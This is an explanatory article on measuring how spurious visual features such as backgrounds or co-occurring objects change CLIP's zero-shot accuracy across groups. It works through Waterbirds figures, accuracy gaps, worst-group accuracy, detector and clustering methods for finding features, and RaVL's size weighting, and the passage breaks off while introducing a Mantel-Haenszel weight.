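# Measuring how much a visual feature shifts zero-shot classification accuracy across groups

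## What does it mean for a zero-shot classifier to depend on a spurious feature?

A vision-language model represents images and texts in one space, where a computer can measure how similar an image is to a sentence. People often use such models for zero-shot classification, which means giving an image the class name whose text is most similar to it, without any training for that task. A correct label can still depend on an irrelevant feature. If most of the butterfly photographs in the training data also showed flowers, the model may label a picture "butterfly" partly because it contains a flower. This may go unnoticed until the model is tested on a butterfly on bare rock or a beetle on a daisy. Researchers look for such dependence by comparing accuracy on images with and without the feature.

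### Labelling an image by comparing it with text

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training adjusted both encoders on batches of 32,768 pairs, moving each image's arrow closer to the arrow of its own text and further from the arrows of the other texts in the batch. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

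To classify a photograph, one writes each candidate class into a sentence, such as "A photo of a butterfly." and "A photo of a beetle." The text encoder computes an embedding for each sentence, and the image encoder computes one for the photograph. The class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph becomes the label:

label(x) = the class c that maximises sim(I(x), T(c))

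where I(x) is the embedding of image x and T(c) the embedding of the sentence for class c. CLIP also multiplies the similarities by a constant and converts them into probabilities. This step keeps their order and so never changes the winner, but it makes small differences look large. Radford and colleagues capped the constant at 100, and at that value a lead of 0.04 in similarity turns into odds of about 55 to 1.

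The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, putting the class name into "A photo of a ..." instead of using it alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 sentences per class raised it by another 3.5.

A spurious feature can influence the classifier mainly because the model encodes the whole photograph as one embedding, without separating the butterfly from the flower it sits on. If flowers and the word "butterfly" often appeared in the same training pairs, moving the embeddings of flower pictures towards those of texts about butterflies reduced the training error. Little in the training data discouraged this unless it also included many flowers without butterflies.

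### Features, groups and the two places where accuracy falls

A class is the category an image belongs to, and a feature is anything visible in the image, such as a wing, a flower or a shoreline. A feature is spurious for a class if it tends to occur with that class but does not make an image belong to it. For the class "butterfly", flowers are spurious but wings are not, because wings are part of what makes something a butterfly. Some cases, such as the yellow of a taxi, are debatable. Splitting each class into images with and without the feature produces groups. Two classes and one feature give four groups, and adding a second feature gives eight. Many papers use "attribute" for feature and "subgroup" or "slice" for group.

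The butterfly example comes from Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, which presents a method for finding and countering spurious correlations in vision-language models fine-tuned on a small, specialised dataset. They point out that a model that has linked flowers to "butterfly" will do badly on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with them. To see why both groups are affected, suppose that a flower adds 0.04 to an image's similarity with the butterfly sentence and leaves its similarity with the beetle sentence unchanged.

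| Image | Similarity to "butterfly" | Similarity to "beetle" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly on a flower | 0.28 | 0.25 | butterfly (right) |
| Butterfly on bare rock | 0.24 | 0.25 | beetle (wrong) |
| Beetle on bare rock | 0.23 | 0.26 | beetle (right) |
| Beetle on a flower | 0.27 | 0.26 | butterfly (wrong) |

The same 0.04 corrects the label of a butterfly that the model would otherwise have missed and makes the model mislabel a beetle that it would have got right, so the flower raises accuracy among butterflies and lowers it among beetles. A butterfly in sharp focus with its wings spread might score 0.31 for "butterfly" and 0.22 for "beetle" without a flower, so adding one doesn't change its label. Accuracy therefore reflects the flower's effect on the scores only through images that were already close calls, and the same effect can lower accuracy by many points on a hard task but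 not at all on an easy one.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper on finding groups where a model fails, describes classifiers for collapsed lung that rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such a classifier misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain and gives false alarms on normal X-rays that show one. The misses are more dangerous, since a patient without a drain may not have been treated yet.

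A model does not necessarily depend on a spurious correlation in a dataset. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men, and image classifiers trained on it often fail on blond men. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, found that CLIP did not have this weakness. However, they found that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers fell by more than 60 points when there was no baby in the picture, and that it most often mislabeled the pacifiers in those pictures as "water bottle".

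### Errors that recur and errors that do not

A single misread image is weak evidence that a classifier depends on a spurious feature. If a model labels one beetle on a daisy "butterfly", the daisy may have caused the error, but so may the pattern on the beetle's back, motion blur, or a mistake in the dataset's labels. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing software, distinguishes systematic errors from random ones, and the distinction also applies to images. Systematic errors share a cause, as when a program always misses a term that its dictionary lacks, while random errors, such as those from novel misspellings, have no common cause and no single fix.

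A list of mistakes doesn't show what caused them, so one has to look for a pattern across a group of images. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) test whether the error rate within one class is much higher on images with the feature than on images without it. (Where a feature helps its own class, as flowers help butterflies, the error rate is much higher on images without it.) Other causes of error, such as blur and odd poses, should affect beetles on daisies about as often as beetles on bark, so they largely cancel out. The threshold for "much higher" is a convention. Liu and colleagues kept only simulated failures in which accuracy differed by at least ten points, as Eyuboglu and colleagues had done.

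A recurring difference can have causes other than correlation between feature and class. Eyuboglu and colleagues also list groups that are rare in the training data and groups whose training labels are often wrong.

### Four accuracies on Waterbirds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the test images, each class is split evenly between land and water, so there are enough birds on mismatched backgrounds to measure accuracy on them.

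Yang and colleagues ran the 2021 version of CLIP that has a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, with no training on Waterbirds, and obtained these accuracies:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 93.44% | 44.92% |
| Waterbirds | 59.03% | 91.59% |

The model is five years old and far behind current ones, but its results still work as an example. There are only two labels, so every landbird the model gets wrong is labelled "waterbird". It gave that label to 6.56% of landbirds on land and 55.08% on water. For waterbirds, the share rose from 59.03% on land to 91.59% on water. A water background thus makes the model label both kinds of bird "waterbird" more often, which raises accuracy on waterbirds and lowers it on landbirds. The bird itself still matters a good deal, since on either background the model labels waterbirds "waterbird" far more often than landbirds.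 A classifier that responded only to the background would score 100% on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and zero on the other two groups.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) supports this reading with evidence from inside the model. When the researchers set the contributions of certain components of CLIP's image encoder to zero, the link between background and predicted bird weakened.

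The source of the link is less clear. CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so it cannot have learned the link from the dataset's 95% mixture. Web photographs of gulls over the sea are one plausible source. The class name is another, because "waterbird" contains the word "water", and a picture of a lake may resemble that text whatever bird is in front of it. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, guard against this class name problem on UrbanCars, a dataset of urban and country cars that varies the background and a second object in the scene. Their sentences name types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", and leave out the words "urban" and "country".

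### Why the average looks healthy

Yang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90.8% for this same model. They follow a custom that Sagawa and colleagues began, which weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training images. Those comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land:

(3,498 × 93.44 + 1,057 × 91.59 + 184 × 44.92 + 56 × 59.03) / 4,795 = 90.8

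The two groups with mismatched backgrounds make up 240 of the 4,795 images, or 5%. Even if the model had misclassified every image in both, its average accuracy would still have been 88.4%. Averages also hide such errors outside laboratories' test sets, because when a feature usually accompanies a class, few images contain one without the other. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* uses the term "hidden stratification" for systems that are accurate on average but much worse on certain subsets, and reports that some of the differences exceed 20%.

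Giving the four groups equal weight lowers the average accuracy to 72.2%, which suggests a problem but doesn't identify the cause. Grouping the images by background alone, with equal weight for the two classes, gives an accuracy of 76.2% on land and 68.3% on water. The gap is only 8 points because water backgrounds raise accuracy for waterbirds, which offsets most of the drop for landbirds. The full effect of the background is visible only when one compares images within a class.

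### Worst-group accuracy

The most common remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. For the ResNet-50 model it is 44.92%, the accuracy for landbirds on water. If a new test set mixed the same four groups in different proportions, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy could not fall below this number, because it would be a weighted mean of the four group accuracies.

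In newer models, average accuracy is still a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Among the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues tested, three with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

But worst-group accuracy can be a misleading measure of dependence on a feature, because it describes one group and dependence is a difference between two. Yang and colleagues also tested a larger CLIP model, with a ViT-L/14 image encoder. It scored 99.29% on landbirds on land and 90.20% on landbirds on water, but 33.96% on waterbirds on land and 55.61% on waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is lower than the ResNet-50 model's, yet the background changes its accuracy less, by 9 points for landbirds and 22 for waterbirds, compared with 49 and 33 for the smaller model. Much of the larger model's error comes from seldom assigning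 the label "waterbird", even over water.

The exact figures also vary with the set-up. For the same ResNet-50 version of CLIP, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 35.36% and an average of 80.64%. Different weights in the average cannot explain the ten-point difference in worst-group accuracy, which more likely comes from the wording of the class sentences. The dataset also has faults. Some of the background photographs already contained birds, and *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) uses a rebuilt Waterbirds without them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version with corrected labels. Comparisons are therefore safest between numbers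 from the same paper.

All of these calculations require knowing which background each bird appears on. Sagawa and colleagues knew this because they had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. Ordinary collections of animal photographs usually label the animal but not the background.

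## How is the accuracy gap measured when nobody has labelled the feature?

When a dataset labels only one object in each image, researchers first have to identify what else the images show, often without knowing which feature to look for. Yang and colleagues search the images for named objects, while Varma and colleagues group similar-looking parts of images without naming them. Both then compare the model's accuracy on images with and without the feature.

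### Subtracting within each class

Yang and colleagues measure the effect of a feature s on a set of images D with a simple difference, the accuracy gap:

gap(D, s) = accuracy on the images in D with s − accuracy on the images in D without s

D can be a whole dataset or a single class, and the choice can change the result completely. Here are the gaps for a water background, calculated from the accuracies that Yang and colleagues report for two CLIP models on Waterbirds:

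| | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds only | +32.6 points | +21.7 points |
| Landbirds only | −48.5 points | −9.1 points |
| Both classes pooled, in the training-set mix | −8.2 points | −37.5 points |

The pooled figure for the ResNet-50 model comes from treating all 1,241 training images with water as one group and all 3,554 with land as another:

water: (1,057 × 91.59 + 184 × 44.92) / 1,241 = 84.7%

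land: (56 × 59.03 + 3,498 × 93.44) / 3,554 = 92.9%

The opposite effects on the two classes largely cancel out, as they do in the equally weighted average. The remaining gap depends on the proportion of birds in each class. If 60% of the birds on each background were waterbirds, the pooled gap would be almost zero.

Pooling can also make a gap look too large. The ViT-L/14 model is much worse at recognising waterbirds than landbirds on either background, and most pictures with water show waterbirds, so its pooled accuracy on water is low mainly because of the birds in those pictures. Its pooled gap makes it appear to depend on the background far more than the ResNet-50 model does, but its gap within each class is smaller. Comparing images of the same class removes this distortion. Yang and colleagues also calculate gaps class by class when they search for unknown features, but they do so because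 spurious correlations are often specific to one class.

Accuracy on images without the feature also has to be compared with accuracy on images that have it, not with accuracy on the whole class. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Singla and others that a classifier recognised 55% of Rhodesian ridgebacks (a breed of dog) but only 24% of those without a collar. The 31-point drop understates the accuracy gap, because the 55% includes the dogs without collars. If half of the dogs wore one, accuracy with a collar would be 86% and the gap would be 62 points.

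### Searching for named objects

Yang and colleagues used an open-vocabulary object detector to find features that nobody had labelled. The detector takes an image and a list of names, draws a box around each object it finds, and gives each box a name and a confidence score. Older detectors could find only a fixed set of categories.

Their detector was OWL-ViT. *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built from an image encoder and a text encoder like CLIP's. The image encoder computes a separate list of numbers for each small patch of the picture and normally merges these into one embedding. Minderer and colleagues removed the merging step so each patch can produce its own box and its own similarity to every name on the list. They then trained the model further on images in which people had drawn boxes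 around objects. Because images and names pass through separate encoders, OWL-ViT can check a picture against thousands of names at once.

It is far from perfect. On LVIS, a test with 1,203 categories, a version that started from CLIP's encoders reached an average precision of 34.6 out of 100. Missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes all lower this score. The same version reached 31.2 on rare categories for which it had seen no boxes in training.

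Yang and colleagues took their list of names from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed descriptions of the objects in them. They removed names that were themselves classes in the dataset under study, which means that the search cannot reveal one class serving as a cue for another. They ran the detector on ImageNet's training images, since the validation set has only 50 images per class. For each class they kept the five features with the largest gaps, ranked these across all classes, and inspected the top of the ranking by hand. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP they report these examples:

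| Class | Feature | Label it was most often confused with | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | baby | water bottle | 62.1 points |
| Can opener | can | letter opener | 45.2 points |
| Eraser | hand | pencil case | 18.5 points |
| Whistle | ring | padlock | 15.2 points |
| Pencil sharpener | pencil | pencil case | 8.4 points |

In other places, the paper gives the gap for pacifiers as about 69 points. One of those places refers to the validation images, where accuracy without a baby was 30.8%. The 62.1 figure probably comes from the much larger training set. The class has 50 validation images, so a few pictures are enough to account for the difference.

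A person still has to decide whether a feature is spurious, because a large gap can also come from something that belongs to the class. A baby is clearly not part of a pacifier. The can is harder to judge, since cans and can openers have similar metal parts, and a classifier that responds to shiny metal edges would benefit from both. Can openers also vary a lot in shape, and Yang and colleagues show that the model can classify an unusual opener correctly when a can is beside it, which hides a weakness in recognising the opener itself.

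This check takes little work, because the person judges a pair such as "pacifier and baby" once instead of labelling every image. But it doesn't correct how the detector sorted the images, so if the detector overlooked a baby in a picture, that picture stays in the group without babies.

Ranking features from the largest positive gap down also favours those that help a class. Water in pictures of landbirds has a gap of −48.5 points, so it would come at the bottom of the list, even though it is evidence of the same dependence on water as the positive gap for waterbirds.

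### How well can a detector tell whether something is there?

To measure an accuracy gap, the detector has to be right about whether the feature is somewhere in the picture, but the exact position of the box hardly matters. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested this in *DASH* for OWLv2, the successor of OWL-ViT. They were looking for pictures in which a vision-language model reports an object that is not there, and used the detector to confirm that the object was absent. They discarded every picture in which the detector's highest confidence score for the object was above 0.1, a deliberately low threshold.

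They then examined ten of the remaining pictures for each object by hand. The detector had missed the object in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of the misses came from a few kinds of object. They included tiny mountain bikes, plush mice and coloured eggs, but also some pots and faucets in plain view. The miss rate might be lower for ordinary photographs, because another model had already reported the object in all of these pictures, so the object was more likely to be present.

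A low threshold suited Augustin and colleagues because they needed only a clean set of pictures without the object. Measuring an accuracy gap requires two clean groups, and lowering the threshold to catch more flowers also puts more flowerless pictures in the flower group. The number of these errors depends heavily on the detector. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) includes a test on 4,400 forest images with no people in them. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector GLIP found about 21 "persons" per image and at least one in every image. OmDet-Turbo and GroundingDINO raised false alarms in 43% and 27% of the images, and OWLv2 in none. For several detectors, false alarms became much rarer when the list of names to search for also included people's belongings. The groups can therefore change with the other names on the list, even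 if the feature of interest and the images stay the same.

Newer detectors estimate separately whether a feature is present. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe a model from Meta that first estimates whether the named thing is in the image, then multiplies each candidate object's score by this estimate. They measured the yes-or-no answers with a correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement with the truth and 0 means guessing. On a test that includes names of absent things easily mistaken for something in the picture, SAM 3 reached 0.82 and human annotators 0.94. On their combined measure of presence and location, SAM 3 scored more than twice as high as OWLv2.

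The separate presence estimate can also hide features. According to *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026), another part of the model can locate camouflaged objects and edges, but a low presence score then suppresses them. The same happens with other concepts of context and structure. This is a drawback here because many spurious features belong to the setting rather than to an object.

The list of names no longer has to be fixed in advance. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) studies systems in which a language model names the objects in each scene and a detector then locates them. Such systems could find features missing from Visual Genome, but would still miss visual patterns without a common name. The paper also shows that human labels can be misleading when used to check a detector, because most of the boxes counted as errors were correct detections of objects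 that the annotators of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, had not marked. Augustin and colleagues found the same problem when they re-examined 137 pictures in which a model had detected an object missing from COCO's labels. The object was present in 35 of them, and another 31 were ambiguous.

### Grouping similar regions

Varma and colleagues object that this approach depends on the quality of the detector and needs a person to verify the results. Their own method, RaVL, cuts images into regions and treats each set of similar-looking regions, called a feature cluster, as one visual feature, without using a list of names.

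The regions can be equal parts of the image, such as quadrants, or boxes from a region proposal network, which marks places likely to contain an object without naming it. RaVL embeds each region with the image encoder of the model under test. It uses RoIAlign, which takes the part of the encoder's feature grid that covers the region and resamples it to a standard size so that regions of different sizes can be compared.

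RaVL then groups the region embeddings using the K-medoids algorithm, which chooses K regions as centres and assigns every other region to the centre it resembles most by cosine similarity. The algorithm keeps changing the centres as long as this makes the clusters tighter. Each centre is a piece of a photograph, so a person can look at it to get an idea of what the cluster contains.

The number of clusters has to come from somewhere, and RaVL chooses it by silhouette score. For a single region the score is

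silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the region's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the region sits well inside its cluster, and a negative value that it would fit better elsewhere. RaVL tries every K from twice to five times the number of classes and keeps the one with the highest average score. With ten classes, it tries 20 to 50 clusters.

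Too few clusters would merge flowers with leaves. With too many, red and yellow flowers may fall into separate clusters, and the group "without" red flowers then includes butterflies on yellow ones. The silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are, but a high score does not guarantee that they match features a person would recognise.

Varma and colleagues also sometimes depart from the rule. For a scene dataset with 397 classes, they fixed the number of clusters at 794 to save computation. For chest X-rays with two classes, they tried 20 to 50 clusters, and the score was highest with 24 for one version of a medical model and 20 for another. The images were the same, but their embeddings clustered differently in each model. Since 20 was the smallest number they tried, a smaller one might have scored higher.

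RaVL counts an image as having the feature if at least one of its regions belongs to the feature's cluster. For each class, it calculates the accuracy gap between images with and without the feature, then multiplies that gap by the size weight. Nobody has to guess the feature in advance, but someone still has to look at the regions to say what it is.

Using the tested model's own embeddings is useful because the clusters reflect distinctions that the model makes, but RaVL may therefore miss features that the model does not separate well. For example, a model that has linked flowers to butterflies might place the two so close together that they share a cluster. Nearly every butterfly picture would then count as having the "feature", leaving few or none without it for comparison. Trying more clusters than there are classes makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

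Some features don't form a region. Varma and colleagues say that RaVL is not designed to find global features such as image brightness or a person's gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that object detectors also miss lighting and contrast. They suggest adding information about contrast, blur, lighting and camera angle to the images and measuring gaps for these too. This is easy for brightness once someone thinks to check it, since a program can calculate it from the pixels and split each class into lighter and darker pictures.

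### What errors in grouping do to the gap

Any automatic method will put some images in the wrong group. For one class, let α be the share of images in the "with" group that actually lack the feature, and β the share in the "without" group that actually have it. Let p₁ and p₀ be the model's true accuracies with and without the feature. If the misplaced images are otherwise typical, the measured accuracies are mixtures of the true ones:

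"with" group: (1 − α) × p₁ + α × p₀

"without" group: β × p₁ + (1 − β) × p₀

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove this relation in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, which studies whether classifiers treat groups equally when some records of group membership are wrong. Random errors shrink the gap, and when α and β add up to 1 it disappears, because the groups no longer carry any information about the feature. The same effect occurs in epidemiological studies of harmful exposures. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that, in data on individuals, misclassifying who was exposed biases the estimated effect towards zero if the errors are equally common among the sick and the healthy.

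How much the measured gap shrinks depends on both the detector and how common the feature is. Suppose a detector recognises water in 90% of the pictures that have it and reports it in 10% of those that don't. In the Waterbirds test set, half of the waterbirds are on water, so α and β are both 0.1, and the 32.6-point gap for waterbirds would be measured as about 26 points. In the training set, 1,057 waterbirds are on water and only 56 on land. The detector would miss the water in about 106 pictures and put them in the "without" group, where they would outnumber the roughly 50 pictures that do show land. β would then be 0.68 and α less than 0.01, and the measured gap would fall to about 10 points, although neither the model nor the detector has changed.

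The general conversion from a detector's error rates to α and β is a standard one, which *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* applies to reports of pesticide use. If s is the share of images with the feature that the detector finds, t the share of images without it that the detector correctly leaves out, and π the share of the class that has the feature, then

α = (1 − π)(1 − t) / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − t)]

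β = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)t]

One can also estimate α and β by checking a sample from each group by hand, then divide the measured gap by 1 − α − β. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) recommends minimizing α + β when group labels have to be guessed, which would also be a sensible way to choose a detector's threshold.

This assumes that the detector's errors are random. They often won't be, because a blurred or badly lit picture is hard for both the detector and the model under test. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of beetles, half of them on flowers, and the flowers make no difference to the model. Within each half, 250 pictures are sharp and 250 are blurred. The model labels 90% of the sharp pictures and 50% of the blurred ones correctly. The detector finds every flower in the sharp pictures but only 40% of those in the blurred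 ones, and it never reports a flower that isn't there.

| Group according to the detector | Sharp pictures | Blurred pictures | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flower | 250 | 100 | 78.6% |
| Without flower | 250 | 400 | 65.4% |

The true gap is zero, but the measured gap is 13 points because the detector moved 150 hard pictures out of the flower group. Dividing by 1 − α − β would enlarge this false gap.

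The risk is probably greater if the detector and the tested model are related, as with a version of OWL-ViT built on CLIP, because they may then fail on the same pictures. In RaVL, the tested model supplies both the embeddings used for the groups and the labels. RaVL also counts a picture as having the feature if just one region matches, which can link mistakes in detecting the feature to how hard the picture is to classify. If each region has a 2% chance of landing in a cluster by mistake, a picture with five regions has a 10% chance of wrongly counting as having the feature, and one with 30 regions has a 45% chance. More cluttered pictures would therefore end up in the "with" group by mistake, and if they are harder to classify, the measured gap would be too low.

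*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) gives a general formula for such distortions. It covers medical algorithms whose accuracy is compared across racial and ethnic groups when each patient's group is guessed from surname and address. The bias in a group's error rate depends on how inaccurate the guesses are among patients the algorithm misclassifies and how inaccurate they are among those it classifies correctly. Without knowing the true groups, one can at least calculate how the result would change over a plausible range of guessing errors.

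People can usually see whether an image contains the feature, so a hand check should compare how often the detector missed it in pictures the model got right and in pictures it got wrong. In the beetle example, the detector misses the flower in 21% of the flower pictures that the model labels correctly and in 50% of those it labels wrongly. Comparing the gap across classes can also help distinguish detector errors from an effect of the flower on the model. Missed flowers in blurred pictures would tend to produce a positive gap for both beetles and butterflies, whereas a model that takes flowers as a sign of "butterfly" should do better on butterflies with flowers and worse on beetles with them.

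## What does weighting by group size add?

Suppose one of fifty butterfly photographs also shows a mushroom, and the model mislabels that photograph. The model's accuracy on butterflies with mushrooms is then 0%, so a single mistake can produce an accuracy gap of up to 100 points. A search through dozens of features in many classes will find many such gaps. RaVL therefore multiplies the gap in each class by a size weight, which is small when either group is only a small part of the class.

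### The formulas

Take one feature cluster and one class. Let n_in be the number of images in the class that have the feature and n_out the number that lack it, and let p_in and p_out be the model's accuracy on each group. Varma and colleagues define

size weight: w = 2 × min(n_in, n_out) / (n_in + n_out)

weighted gap = w × (p_in − p_out)

total weighted gap = the sum of |weighted gap| over all classes in which the feature occurs

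The factor of 2 makes the weight 1 when the groups are equal in size. The weight falls in proportion to the smaller group's share of the class, to 0.5 when that share is 25% and 0.1 when it is 5%. If every image in the class has the feature, accuracy without the feature can't be computed, but the weight is 0, so the class adds nothing to the total.

Varma and colleagues call the total the cluster performance gap and use it to rank features. They reason that a spurious correlation causes consistent rather than isolated errors, so the ranking should favour features that account for many errors. In their tests, the weighted version found planted features more often than the unweighted one.

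The weighted gap ranges from −1 to 1. It is negative for beetles if flowers make the model mistake them for butterflies. The paper's stated range of 0 to 1 applies only to the absolute value. The total can be as high as the number of classes in which the feature occurs, since each class can contribute as much as 1.

Totals from tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore hard to compare. On SUN397, which has 397 classes of scene photographs, the top-ranked feature had an average total of 9.9 across ten models. On chest X-rays with two classes, the average across two medical models was 0.08. Varma and colleagues note in a footnote that the X-ray total is lower because it sums over fewer classes. Dividing by the number of classes gives 0.025 for the scenes and 0.04 for the X-rays, which reverses the order.

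Summing over classes also affects the ranking within a single dataset, because a feature that occurs in many classes can build a high total from small gaps. A feature with a weighted gap of 0.01 in each of 200 classes scores 2, while one that completely determines the result in a single evenly divided class scores 1. In one version of CLIP, RaVL found a cluster of shop signs whose presence changed accuracy on fast food restaurants by 48.2 points. That class added at most 0.48 to the cluster's total. The lowest total for a top-ranked feature in any of the ten models was 5.1, so if the signs were this model's top-ranked feature, more than nine tenths of their score came from other classes.

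### How much can one image change?

In the mushroom example, the size weight is 2 × 1/50 = 0.04. Even if the model labels the other 49 butterflies correctly, the weighted gap is only −0.04. In a class with 25 images in each group, one extra error lowers a group's accuracy by 4 points, and because the weight is 1, the weighted gap also changes by 0.04. The two results match because the formula can be rearranged as

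weighted gap = 2 × [min(n_in, n_out) × (p_in − p_out)] / (n_in + n_out)

The absolute value of the part in square brackets is how many more, or fewer, images in the smaller group the model labels correctly than it would with the larger group's accuracy. The weighted gap is twice this number divided by n, the number of images in the class, so changing the result for one image moves the gap by at most 2/n.

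This makes it possible to work out roughly how many images lie behind a published score. Both medical models were variants of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images. For the variant with a ResNet-50 image encoder, Varma and colleagues report that accuracy on enlarged hearts was 15.3 points higher when the X-ray showed metal clips from the patient's clothing. The total weighted gap of this model's top-ranked feature was 0.041. The accuracies in the paper imply that roughly 110 of the 489 X-rays had the label for an enlarged heart. If the clips were the top-ranked feature, the 15.3-point gap corresponds to at most

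0.041 × 110 / 2 = 2.3 images

A gap of 15 points sounds substantial, but here it may amount to two X-rays.

### The same accuracies can give very different totals

The size weight depends on the mix of images used for testing. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each class is on land and half on water, so both weights are 1. The accuracies that Yang and colleagues report for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP then give

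1 × 0.326 + 1 × 0.485 = 0.81

where the first term is for waterbirds and the second for landbirds. In the training images, only 56 of 1,113 waterbirds are on land and 184 of 3,682 landbirds are on water. Both weights drop to about 0.10, and with exactly the same accuracies the total becomes

0.101 × 0.326 + 0.100 × 0.485 = 0.08

The same calculation for the larger CLIP model, and for an imaginary classifier that responds only to the background, gives these totals:

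| | Equal groups | Training-set mix |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Background-only classifier | 2.00 | 0.20 |

A classifier that ignored the bird would score 0.20 on the training-set mix, less than the 0.31 that ViT-L/14 scores on equal groups. The order within each column is sensible, so we can use the total to compare models tested on the same groups of images. RaVL doesn't guarantee the same groups or weights even when the images are the same, because its clusters can differ from model to model.

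The total is lowest where the feature and the class almost always occur together. This is a drawback because a model is most likely to learn a link between flowers and butterflies from data in which nearly every butterfly sits on a flower. Test images from the same source as the training images will probably have the same imbalance, so the weight will shrink the gap that the search is meant to find.

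Varma and colleagues avoided this in their controlled tests by choosing evaluation images in which the feature and the class were uncorrelated, as in the Waterbirds test set. With an ordinary photo collection, an evaluator would first have to find more pictures of butterflies without flowers, which is hard to do before suspecting that flowers matter.

Dividing the total by the sum of the size weights would remove most of this dependence on the mix. The result is an average gap, which is 41 points for the ResNet-50 model on either mix and doesn't grow with the number of classes. However, the division also removes the protection against isolated errors. If the mushroom occurs in only one class, dividing its weighted gap of 0.04 by its weight of 0.04 gives the original gap of 100 points, so the average would also need a minimum group size.

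### Balanced groups can still be tiny

The size weight measures how evenly a class divides into two groups, regardless of how many images it has. A class with five images in each group gets a weight of 1, while one with 100 images in one group and 900 in the other gets 0.2. Suppose both have an accuracy gap of 20 points. In the small class, the gap amounts to one image, and the weighted gap is 0.20. In the large class, the gap amounts to 20 images in the smaller group, but the weighted gap is 0.04. RaVL's formula therefore gives the one-image difference five times as much influence on the ranking as the 20-image difference.

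The larger class also provides a much better estimate of the gap. If the true accuracy is 80% in every group, the standard error of the gap (how much it typically varies from sample to sample) is 25 points with five images in each group, and 4 points with 100 images in one group and 900 in the other. *HiBug2* (2025), a paper on finding groups of images where a model fails, similarly argues that performance on a group with more images is more likely to carry over to new images of the same kind. The size weight therefore fits its stated purpose only in part. Within a class, it favours features that account for more errors, but it doesn't measure whether the class has enough images for those errors to be a pattern.

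This does no harm when all classes have the same, sufficiently large number of images. The denominator of the weight is then the same for every class, so the weighted gap is proportional to the number of affected images. SUN397 meets the condition of equal class sizes better than the condition of enough images. The set that Varma and colleagues used has 19,850 images, or 50 per class, and one image can move a class's weighted gap by 0.04. The average total of 9.9 corresponds to 0.025 per class, which is less than the effect of one image, though it would be higher for a feature that occurs in only some of the classes. The total adds up absolute values, so small chance differences in opposite directions accumulate instead of cancelling out.

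The X-ray classes contain roughly 110 enlarged hearts and 380 other X-rays, so an extra error in the enlarged-heart class's smaller group changes the total more than three times as much as one in the other class's smaller group.

### A weight that counts images

Medical statisticians have long had to combine differences from groups of unequal size. A clinical trial may compare recovery rates with and without a drug at several hospitals, some with many patients and others with few. The Mantel-Haenszel risk difference is a weighted average of the differences at the individual hospitals. Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator*, credit this version to a 1985 paper by Greenland and Robins. If classes take the place of hospitals and the feature takes the place of the drug, the weight of each class is

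n_in × n_out / (n_in + n_out)

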